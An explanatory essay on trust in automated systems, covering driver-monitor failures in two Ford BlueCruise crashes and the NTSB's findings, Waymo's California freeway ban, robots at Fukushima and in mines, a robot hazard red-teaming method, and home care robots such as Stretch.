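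But a single glance at the windshield, as short as 0.2 seconds, reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. She would be looking away from the road 96% of the time, and at 75 mph would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

The San Antonio driver followed a milder version of this pattern in his last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His three glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to recognise a stationary car. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

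The car had warned the driver earlier, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period should be slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the glance that set off the first warning must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. He may also have looked away for longer than the NTSB calculates, because the recordings do not cover the whole period.

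In Philadelphia, the monitor failed in another way. It warned the driver once, 26 seconds before the crash, but for the last five seconds it recorded her as looking at the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. Investigators had a man sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faced the driver, so it could measure the direction of her eyes but could not detect what was between them and the road.

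Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, sets stricter requirements for cars that want its top scores.

| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
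| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Even these rules might not have saved the Honda's driver. If the man in the Ford looked at the road for two full seconds after the second warning, the European count would have restarted from zero, and his remaining four seconds of looking away would not have reached ten. The phone requirement seems more likely to have mattered in Philadelphia, if a drunk driver would have heeded the warning.

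Both failures occur because the monitor measures where a driver's eyes point as a proxy for whether she knows what is happening on the road. Bainbridge's operators satisfied their supervisors by writing numbers in a log. A driver can similarly pass the camera's check by looking at the road without taking in what is happening, perhaps without meaning to.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. It asked Ford to change the driver monitors in its new vehicles so that they add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking, which drivers could switch off, on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to limit speeding more tightly. Ford's optional speed assistance let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph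 over the limit. It was apparently off in Philadelphia, but if it had been on at that maximum setting, it would have allowed 65 mph in the roadworks.

The NTSB made similar requests about monitoring to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, so that the rules would apply to every manufacturer. It also wanted cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer afterwards. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how to design these systems, including their maximum speeds. In the announcement of the findings (NTSB, 2026), its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that manufacturers and federal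 regulators had a duty to make the technology safe.

Ford had said during the investigation that its designers had to balance missed hazards against unnecessary braking, and that it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry's. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it was still researching driver monitors and could write performance standards without outside help, and it presented some early results that November. But in 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more about their automation, which the NTSB had wanted since 2017. The NTSB made a new recommendation on the subject and gave it the status "unacceptable response" from the start.

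The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so they would leave existing monitors unchanged. Meanwhile, Ford has been expanding hands-free driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that the latest version of BlueCruise allows hands-free driving while towing with the 2027 F-150 pickup.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

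Even after a billion miles, the crash figures are too incomplete to show whether BlueCruise is safe. Ford sent NHTSA 35 reports of crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about, and Ford learned of the two described above almost by accident, so any rate calculated from these reports could be far too low. The rate would also have to be compared with the rate for people driving similar cars by hand on the same highways, because those highways are safer than most other roads.

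The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a better comparison in 2024. According to the NTSB, the institute compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and for the same or similar models with only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no reduction in crashes from partial automation. The IIHS concluded that these systems are for convenience. Studies have found that collision warnings and automatic braking do prevent crashes, so an owner who feels safer because of partial automation may be protected by those features instead.

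That study was limited to cars from 2013 to 2019, before hands-free BlueCruise existed. It also compared cars with and without the feature, whether or not anyone was using it at the time. If owners used partial automation for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, their total crashes would fall by only about 5%. The study could easily miss a change that small, whether an increase or a decrease. The result gives no reason to expect a large benefit, but it leaves open whether the automation is somewhat safer or more dangerous than a person while it is switched on.

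### Does monitoring change what drivers do?

Warnings work in the short term, but they did not lastingly change the San Antonio driver's behaviour. About ten minutes of data from his journey include two reminders to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds both times. He must also have looked up after each warning about his eyes, since he later looked down again.

A 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, suggests that he was not unusual. Drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Some of those warnings may have been false, because the systems sense turning force and can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. But drivers who took the instruction seriously would probably not need reminding so often.

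Better automation can also cancel out the benefit of monitoring. Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers did considerably more besides driving, such as using their devices, with a manufacturer's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older one. In a 2024 IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Those who were more comfortable reported doing more things besides driving. The survey doesn't show whether the systems made owners comfortable or attracted people who already were.

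One alternative is to leave drivers more of the work. Some systems let the driver steer along with the car, which makes the car wander slightly within its lane. Fuchs and colleagues reported in 2024 that drivers stayed more engaged as a result. This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, since it keeps the person in control and in practice. It works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, so it gives up the hands-free driving that Ford charges a subscription for.

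None of this research shows how many crashes a stricter monitor would prevent. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar drivers in similar cars with different monitors over many millions of miles. The European Union may provide a rough comparison, because it has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

### When nobody inside is driving

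Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver in several American cities. A passenger can't supervise the car, because she can't see what the software has detected and has no pedals to press. She also learns little about the risk from her own trips, because serious failures are too rare for one person to observe. If she takes 300 trips without an injury, she can be 95% confident only that the chance of injury is below about 1% per trip, which would be far too high for a taxi. She therefore has to rely on what the company and its regulators know.

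By Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo has far better data than Ford does on BlueCruise, because it operates the whole fleet. However, it also chose the human drivers for the comparison and has an obvious interest in the result. The mileage is still small for judging deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving over the same distance would produce only about three.

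An average over all those miles can also hide a weakness in one situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken steps to correct the problem. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.

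The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop its freeway rides everywhere else as well, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides in California twice that year. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its taxis kept running on city streets, and the DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

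Waymo says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A comparison of injury crashes would therefore leave them out, although a car among road workers is plainly dangerous. The 82% figure is compatible with the ban because a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall but worse at recognising a closed lane. The DMV restricted the cars where they had failed and let them continue elsewhere.

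Passengers show some willingness to be vulnerable by getting into the car, but the road workers were never asked. They depend on every driver to understand what a closure means, and have no way of knowing whether an approaching car will respond correctly. Highway patrol officers who slow traffic by driving in front of it rely on the same shared understanding. When the driver is human, the officers can also count on a fear of being stopped and fined.

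Remote staff partly substitute for a driver. Waymo has described them as advising the car when its software cannot resolve a situation, for example by confirming that a lane is closed or proposing a route around an obstacle. The software controls the driving throughout, so the staff do not steer the car remotely (teleoperation).

Bainbridge's account suggests two weaknesses in the arrangement. A remote worker joins partway through a situation, without the minutes of watching that Bainbridge's plant operators relied on to understand what was happening. A stationary car can often wait while the worker catches up, but a car in fast freeway traffic can't wait safely. The arrangement also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. If it classifies a coned-off lane as open, it won't contact anyone, and the car will drive on as the Fords did.

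Waymo still uses some human supervision. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists. They watch the car much as a driver using BlueCruise does, but it is their job and they have trained for it.

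## Working through robots in dangerous places

People who send a robot into a damaged reactor stay out of danger themselves, unlike a driver using BlueCruise, who is in the car if it crashes. The operator still decides what the robot should do, but has to rely on its cameras and other sensors instead of direct sight, touch and sound. This removes cues that a driver would have, such as the feel of a slippery road or the sound of a wheel scraping.

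An operator can therefore risk some mistakes that a driver can't, because those mistakes only wreck a machine. But other people often work near these robots or go in after them, and their safety depends on an operator who may not see them.

### Who decides each movement

In direct teleoperation, an operator controls the robot's every movement. In supervised autonomy, the operator only sets a goal and watches. In shared control, the operator steers and software adjusts the commands, for example by stopping the robot before it hits a wall.

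According to NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the bulldozers at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, Australia, can each run with a driver in the cab, by remote manual control, or semi-autonomously. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator assigns a dozer to a strip of ground called a slot and makes the first push by remote control to record the terrain. The dozer then pushes earth and reverses by itself. After 12 passes without intervention, the operator has to reconnect to the dozer before it will continue. Like a driver monitoring system, this rule is a check on the supervisor, but it only establishes that someone is at the controls, not that they have looked at what is behind the dozer.

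With direct teleoperation, the operator relies mainly on the picture and the connection. With supervised autonomy, they also rely on the software's map and its choice of movements. An operator with years of experience steering a robot by hand may not know how well it steers itself.

### Where robots do dangerous work now

At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, people still direct most robot movements or plan them in advance. In June 2026, the plant's owner, TEPCO, began removing 615 fuel assemblies from a storage pool in the Unit 2 building. Radiation near the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour (Jiji Press, *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins*, 2026). A worker there would receive 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit for radiation workers in Japan, in four to seven hours. Workers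 therefore operate the cranes from a control room. One of them told reporters that they had practised repeatedly with mock assemblies of almost the same shape and weight (*Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly*, 2026). Such practice lets operators learn what the equipment can do while mistakes have only minor consequences.

Work inside the Fukushima reactors is slower. In March 2026, a drone filmed a hole in Unit 3's pressure vessel and what is probably melted fuel, according to Associated Press' *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026). On 2 October, TEPCO began feeding a robotic arm into Unit 2. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm will spend about half a year cutting away obstacles with water jets and collecting images and 3D data. TEPCO has so far retrieved about 0.9 grams of fuel debris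 from the reactor and hopes to retrieve several grams next year. Kim's *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO also plan to form a consortium on autonomous, AI-controlled robots. These may include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes.

Bomb disposal teams have long driven robots up to suspicious objects by remote control. Firefighters and rescuers also mostly use fully teleoperated robots with limited skills, according to Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022) in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*. They explain that automated skills were still far less reliable than a person's, and that emergency crews did not accept full autonomy. Their project with the fire brigade in Graz, Austria, aimed to build a robot that could search hazardous areas, clear debris from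 entrances and turn valves. The robot would switch between teleoperation and semi-autonomous operation depending on the task and how much the operator trusted it.

*Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2019) describes plans for teams of ground, air and underwater robots to inspect and service offshore oil platforms and wind farms. One person would supervise a whole team, setting goals such as "inspect the north tower" and approving or changing the robots' plans.

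Mines have gone furthest with autonomy. The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026). At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, the companies say 78 converted driverless trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material (*Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, The Construction Index, 2026). Mine operators can close their roads to the public and decide who may enter, so driverless trucks have a much easier task than driverless taxis. But people still drive water carts and excavators there, and mechanics have to climb onto trucks that break down.

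### What the operator cannot see

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. Operators can easily lose it when they see through a camera. An operator may drive past a doorway without noticing it, or fail to see that a cable has caught on the robot's rear track.

Delay makes this worse. If the picture reaches the operator half a second late and the command to stop takes another half second to reach the robot, a robot moving at one metre per second travels an extra metre, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Operators often cope by moving the robot a little and waiting to see the result. This is very slow, but safe if the robot can stand still without danger. A signal between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes each way, so an operator on Earth cannot steer a robot on Mars around an obstacle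 it is about to hit.

TEPCO's work in Unit 2 is an unusually detailed field record of how operators can manage with poor information. It began with an extendable device that workers had to position partly by hand. In August 2024, they stopped the first attempt because five of the 1.5-metre pipes used to push the device were in the wrong order and they could not fix this within their radiation time limit, Newsday reported. TEPCO suspended the work again after finding on 17 September that footage from the cameras at the tip was not reaching the control room properly, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The device brought out less than a gram of debris that November. The stops delayed the work by weeks, but if operators had driven the device into an obstacle they could not see, nobody could have gone in to free it.

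The new arm is about 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has to pass through a gap with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains that operators use a mouse to run programs that move the arm along a path chosen beforehand, rather than steering it freehand. Engineers developed and tested these programs on full-size mock-ups. Operators follow the arm's movement on cameras and in a virtual 3D model.

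TEPCO also tested several things it could have taken on trust. When it exposed the arm's cameras to radiation, it could not confirm the resistance the manufacturer had specified, so it replaced the most exposed cameras with a type it had used before. The replacements matched their specification, but their specified resistance was still below the dose planned for the job, so a second robot with two arms will swap them as they wear out. TEPCO also found that operators could bring the arm back with every camera off, using only the control program and the virtual model. This works as long as the model is accurate. If a cable has fallen across the route since the last scan, the model will still show the route as clear.

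During on-site checks in July 2026, the brake on one joint of the robot arm would not release, although the joint had passed its tests after maintenance. TEPCO found the fault while the arm was still outside the reactor.

### The dozer nobody was watching

On 27 May 2019, three dozers were working semi-autonomously at Wilpinjong. A trainee, with an experienced operator alongside, supervised them from a trailer. Nearby, a man was using a 120-tonne excavator to scrape loose rock from the pit wall. He believed all the dozers had moved to the southern end while he was at lunch. He and the remote operators had discussed the afternoon's work, but not where each dozer was.

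The remote operators' screen showed four camera views from the dozer they had selected and two small views from each of the others. The operators were watching one dozer when another stopped pushing, so they switched to the stopped dozer to find the fault. Meanwhile, the third dozer finished a push and reversed normally along its slot, just as the excavator moved into the slot.

The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and then hit it several more times as it tried to reach its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator's driver had tried to call the control room, but the radio channel was busy. In a preliminary release, the NSW Resources Regulator (2019) noted that he had no other way to stop the dozer. He was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged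 the ladder.

Neither the dozer's software nor the remote operators could locate the excavator. It lacked the Caterpillar tracking system that the dozers used, and a damaged sensor had disabled the different system it did have. A ridge of earth should also have separated the excavator from the slot, but it was missing. Cameras overlooking the whole area could have helped, but nobody had reset them that day.

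A particular weakness of having one person supervise several dozers is that one stopped by a fault draws the operator's attention away from those working properly, which are still moving and can hit someone. The mine had gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, and the NSW Resources Regulator found that the mine's risk assessment had not considered whether the extra movements called for extra protection.

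The collision is better evidence of poor situation awareness than of overtrust, because the investigation does not establish what the remote operators thought the dozer could detect. The excavator driver was mistaken about where the dozers were, not about how well they could avoid him.

Afterwards, the mine fitted the excavator with a satellite positioning system that raises an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area now carries a device that can stop all semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. The mine had considered collision avoidance before the accident but decided it was not reasonably practicable.

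### Stopped trucks and missing roads

When a robot pauses without explanation, people have to work out why, and they may get it wrong. In 2021, two workers in Western Australia walked up to two driverless haul trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator, DMIRS, explains that both trucks were still connected but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection. The system keeps trucks out of a safety zone around any vehicle it can't locate. Staff thought the two trucks had lost their own connection and could not start again by themselves.

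When staff switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, its safety zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward as the workers were about to board. One worker climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

The trucks had status lights, but the workers did not check them. DMIRS suggested that earlier communication problems might have made the workers less alert to the danger. It also found that people did not clearly understand how the trucks behaved in their different modes. The workers relied on a mistaken explanation from colleagues, not on a false report from the trucks. They still overtrusted the truck, because they misjudged what it could do when stopped and wrongly relied on it to stay still. However, the mistake was easy to make because the truck's harmless and dangerous pauses looked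 so similar.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states easy to recognise on the ground. It also wanted mines to assess the risk before letting staff override safety controls.

Maps can mislead people in the same way. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The turning was in the control system but was not signed or marked on the ground, and the cart's driver, coming the other way, did not expect the truck to cross his path. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries. A screen in the cart could show the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware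 of that path when they collided.

A map can also show the roads accurately but leave out their condition. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two driverless trucks at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost their grip after heavy rain in March 2019 and collided at 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Western Australian mines run such trucks from control rooms on site and in Perth, about a thousand kilometres from Jimblebar. In a statement carried by the trucking magazine Fully Loaded, the regulator said it was critical that operators verify local conditions.

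These reports explain how accidents happen but not how often. The millions of tonnes that driverless trucks have moved don't show how often the trucks collide, and a fair comparison would also need the collision rate for trucks with drivers at similar mines. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis, was the first study to evaluate driverless truck incidents at a mine, more than a decade after the trucks came into commercial use.

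### Taking control back too early

Regulators investigate collisions and near misses, so they see few cases of operators trusting a robot too little. An operator who takes over from a robot that was doing well usually loses only time. But the delay can be serious in a rescue, and an operator who steers one robot by hand has less attention for the others.

Operators are more likely to undertrust a robot that is far away. Hastie and colleagues note that people tend to trust robots less when the robots are out of sight, and that a broken connection leaves an operator with several possible explanations for what a robot is doing. They give the example of an underwater vehicle that spirals upwards to get a satellite fix on its position, which looks like a malfunction. If the operator interrupts the vehicle, its position becomes less certain. An operator who can ask why it is spiralling and get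 that answer has no reason to interfere.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help. Frering and colleagues report a study in which people trusted a research robot more and performed better when it explained why it had failed to plan a movement. Better performance is useful in any case, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before.

Hastie and colleagues also tested how much control a supervisor should have. They gave 25 people three minutes to deal with a simulated emergency on an oil rig, working through a robot assistant that a hidden researcher helped to run. Participants chose which robots to send and where in one version, and agreed to each step the assistant proposed in the other. Everyone tried both, and trust did not differ significantly between them. But people who began with less control expected the assistant to make errors a median of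 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began with more.

This is weak evidence for giving new operators less control. The difference appeared in only one item of a 14-item questionnaire. If the items were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one result looking significant would still be about 50%. The test statistic is also too large for 25 answers, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's two questionnaires as coming from different people. The experiment did not establish how many errors participants should have expected, so the lower figure could be overtrust.

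### Looking for hazards before the task

At Wilpinjong and in the 2021 near miss, people relied on unwritten assumptions that the slot was empty and that a stopped truck would stay stopped. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), by Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan, proposes a way to find such assumptions in advance. A red team attacks its own side's plan to expose weaknesses. In this version, people work with computer programs to look for weaknesses in the robot's model of its surroundings.

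The model consists of a set of states S, such as "the sample is within reach" or "a person is in the workspace", and a set of actions A. Each round of questioning has three steps. Suppose that a robot has to put a rock sample in a drawer:

1. The program lists possible combinations of a state, an action and the state that follows. One might be that the robot lets go of the sample and it lands on the floor. The team decides which combinations are possible and how the robot should respond to them.
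2. The program lists what each action takes for granted. Placing the sample assumes that the drawer is open beforehand and that the sample is inside afterwards. The team may add a check or a backup plan.
3. The program asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this kind of work. The team uses the answers to revise the model, and the next round begins.

Sheetz and colleagues argue that people have to take part in the third step because computers should not make the moral judgements involved in deciding which risks matter. The team stops when it considers the remaining possibilities negligible. It also keeps the earlier models, since a simpler one may be enough for some tasks.

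The researchers tried this in eight imagined settings, including a lunar habitat, a home with children and pets, and two film plots. After five rounds in each, they gave a standard planning program 50 tasks per setting, with failures drawn at random from independent documents. The program found a safe plan for 350 of the 400 tasks (87.5%). Its success rate ranged from 64% for a nuclear attack inspired by *The Iron Giant* to 100% for household assembly and repairs. In a separate test with a Mars science team, the benefit of further rounds levelled off after about the sixth.

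There were also 12 trials with real robots. A robot arm in a mock lunar habitat handled all seven of its trials safely. For instance, it stopped when a person entered its workspace, and it asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. Valkyrie, a humanoid robot in a household setting, succeeded in three of its five trials. It failed the other two because it did not detect the hazard. The software identified some hazards by colour, and the lighting changed how the colours looked. Whenever the robots detected a hazard, they responded appropriately.

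Better planning therefore can't make up for poor perception. The perfect score in the lunar habitat is limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails one time in three would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding seven times in a row. In the planning results, a plan counts as safe if it works in the model, but it may still fail in a real building.

The team was very small. ChatGPT suggested changes to the model, one of the researchers narrowed them to between two and five at each step, and a simple scripted chatbot asked the questions. Sheetz and colleagues say future work should bring in independent experts. They also present the method as a way for robots to earn operators' trust, but the tests did not measure trust. They also did not compare the method with an ordinary hazard review by experienced staff, and a mine or nuclear plant would need that comparison before adopting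 it.

I think the method would have been more useful in the 2021 near miss than at Wilpinjong. The workers in the near miss did not expect a stopped truck to drive off when staff deactivated another vehicle, but a list of what could follow "truck stopped" might well have included that possibility. The Wilpinjong mine had already identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard and decided against it, so another search would have found the same hazard without changing that decision.

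### When the robot marks a room as safe

Suppose a robot drives through a pump room after a leak at a chemical plant and sends back the message "room safe". The operator can see only part of the room on camera and has no other way to check. A colleague is waiting at the door to go in and close a valve. Should the operator send her in?

How much to trust a robot that marks a room as safe depends partly on how often the robot is wrong. If 100 out of 1,000 rooms are dangerous, and the robot detects 90 of those and never raises a false alarm, it will mark 910 rooms as safe. Ten of these, or 1 in 91, are dangerous. The robot's marking therefore raises the chance that a room is safe from 90% to 98.9%.

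Whether that is enough depends on what is at stake. If the harm from entering a dangerous room is 500 times the benefit of closing the valve now, entering is worthwhile only when the room is at least 99.8% likely to be safe, so the colleague should wait. If someone is lying unconscious inside, the benefit of entering is far greater. If the harm is only twice the benefit, the threshold is 67%, and entering would have been worthwhile even without the robot's message. With these numbers, the message changes the decision only when the threshold is between 90% and 98.9%.

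Suppose a robot reports that a room is free of hazards, and its operator, who can't check the room himself, sends a colleague in to close a valve. The operator overtrusts the robot if he does this because he thinks it misses one hazard in a thousand, when it misses one in ten. His reliance is reasonable if he knows the true rate and the stakes justify the risk. Acting on an unverified report isn't necessarily overtrust, since people send in robots because they can't check for themselves, and a robot would be of little use if its operator never acted on such reports.

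But the operator may not know how often the robot is wrong, perhaps because nobody has measured it. In that case, the main flaw is in the procedure, which requires him to risk a colleague's life without knowing the robot's error rate. "Room safe" is also a poor message. The robot may have measured only gas at knee height along its route, which wouldn't tell him about a weak floor or the corner behind the pump. A message that lists what the robot measured, where, and what it could not see would help him judge whether the room is safe.

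A second check can also help. If another sensor misses one hazard in ten, as the robot does, and its misses are unrelated to the robot's, only one of the 901 rooms that pass both checks is dangerous. That is safe enough to send the colleague in to close the valve. But if bad lighting makes both sensors miss the same hazards, the second check adds nothing. The colleague could carry her own gas detector, which would at least take readings where she is standing.

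## Depending on a care robot in old age

An older woman who doubts the robot that steadies her on the way to the bathroom may have nobody else to ask for help. She depends on the robot, meaning she would be much worse off without it and has no acceptable substitute. By contrast, an operator who doubts a robot's report on a pump room can wait or have a colleague check with a separate gas detector.

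Dependence on a care robot concerns a person's alternatives, not her opinion of the robot. Suppose she walks to the bathroom once a night and falls on one trip in 20 when she goes alone, or about 18 times a year. With the robot she falls on one trip in 50, or about seven times a year. She is right to use it, and also right to think it unreliable. If she could have a night aide instead and would then fall on only one trip in 1,000, choosing the robot would be a mistake, even though the robot and her trust in it would be the same.

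Many families have few alternatives. In-home help for someone with dementia costs American families nearly $6,000 a month on average, and long-term care more than $100,000 a year, according to *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). There are also too few aides, even for families who can pay.

Dependence on a care robot can grow once a family starts using it. Relatives arrange their days around it, the family cancels some of an aide's hours, and the older person gets out of practice at the tasks the robot does. If the robot then breaks, or the company that runs its software closes, the family may be worse off than before they had it.

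### The Stretch robot in Durham

Brenda and Brian Marquis live in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has had a brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and now has dementia. Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. Both are 59, younger than most people who need this kind of care. O'Brien (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* that they struggled to find home aides, and that Brenda wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs.

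They got a Stretch 4 instead, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper and a screen for a face, which costs nearly $30,000. They call it Robbie. Several times a day it leaves its charging station and prompts Brian to eat lunch or drink water, or asks him a yes-or-no question about whether he wants to exercise. If he agrees, it plays an exercise video for him. A list on the wall sets out the routine, which includes medicine reminders and washing prompts that start only after he has gone into the bathroom.

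Brian told O'Brien that he could not remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot had "set me free almost". Brenda used to order groceries because she was afraid to leave Brian for long. Now she goes to the shop herself, and says she could go to a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him".

The robot gives Brian reminders, but none of the tasks O'Brien describes would help him if he choked on his lunch. Brenda may have allowed for this, since she knows better than anyone what he can safely do alone for an hour. But she can't learn from months of punctual reminders how the robot would handle an emergency. If her trust had high specificity, in Lee and See's sense, she could rely on the robot for lunch and still arrange for a neighbour to look in.

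The university has tried its software in other homes. Sanborn describes pilot studies with five families, each lasting about six months. One household wanted a reminder to go for a walk when the temperature rose above 65°F. Another needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, called the system a research prototype maintained by graduate students.

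*Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a student poster by Downs on two of the households, describes one routine. Motion sensors report where a man is, and if he stands at the microwave for longer than a set time, the software treats this as a sign of confusion. The robot then drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave. Both caregivers reported a lighter burden, and one said the benefits outweighed the work she put in. Downs warns of a "dual burden", in which the caregiver has to look after the robot as well, and notes that the team could not offer technical support around the clock.

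This matters more for someone who depends on the robot than for someone who merely likes it. *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the Marquis case, recommends that families settle beforehand who charges the robot, who updates its schedule, who will notice if the connection drops, and who takes over when it makes a mistake. In the Marquis household, most of this would presumably fall to Brenda, who may be out shopping when the robot needs help.

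Few people could copy the arrangement now. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page, the manufacturer will invite only a small number of people to use Stretch at home, with its engineers and an occupational therapist taking part.

### Whose trust is at stake

In care, the person who decides to rely on the robot often isn't the person it can hurt, whereas a driver who overtrusts her car is usually among those at risk. Brenda decides whether to go out and leave Brian with the robot, and he is alone if it fails. In a nursing home, a manager buys the robot and an aide operates it, but a resident is the one in the sling.

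These people also want different things from the robot. One man in the New Hampshire pilots asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes on walks, then came to resent it. Jing Wang, who studies the ethics of the project, told Sanborn that the reminder had begun to affect his sense of independence. A relative worried about falls might want to keep it, because she judges it by whether he walks without an accident. He may think the robot works perfectly and still want it to stop reminding him. Cameras cause a similar conflict. They let a daughter check on her father, who may trust the robot but not want his daughter watching him. The New Hampshire team is looking into wearable sensors for families who don't want cameras.

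The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on surveys by Kyung Hee University in South Korea, which found that older people and nursing-home workers had different priorities for what they wanted from robots. The researchers surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community and 115 nursing-home workers.

| | Older people | Nursing-home workers |
|---|---|---|
| Area of greatest demand | Emergencies and safety | Moving people, for example from bed to wheelchair |
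| Most wanted function | Safety checks while using the bathroom or bathing (32.7%) | Walking alongside residents to prevent falls (39.1%) |

The staff rated moving people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, so a robot that lifts would help them most. But 31.7% of the older people worried about robots touching their bodies. Their most common concern, at 41.3%, was that the robot would be hard to use, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit. With only 104 respondents, each of these percentages could be off by about nine points. The two surveys also covered different populations, and nursing-home residents who need lifting may feel differently from people who still live independently.

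The wider public is more reluctant. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports that most people say no when asked if they want a robot to care for them. Their answer might change if the survey offered a choice between a robot and a realistic alternative, such as waiting an hour for an aide.

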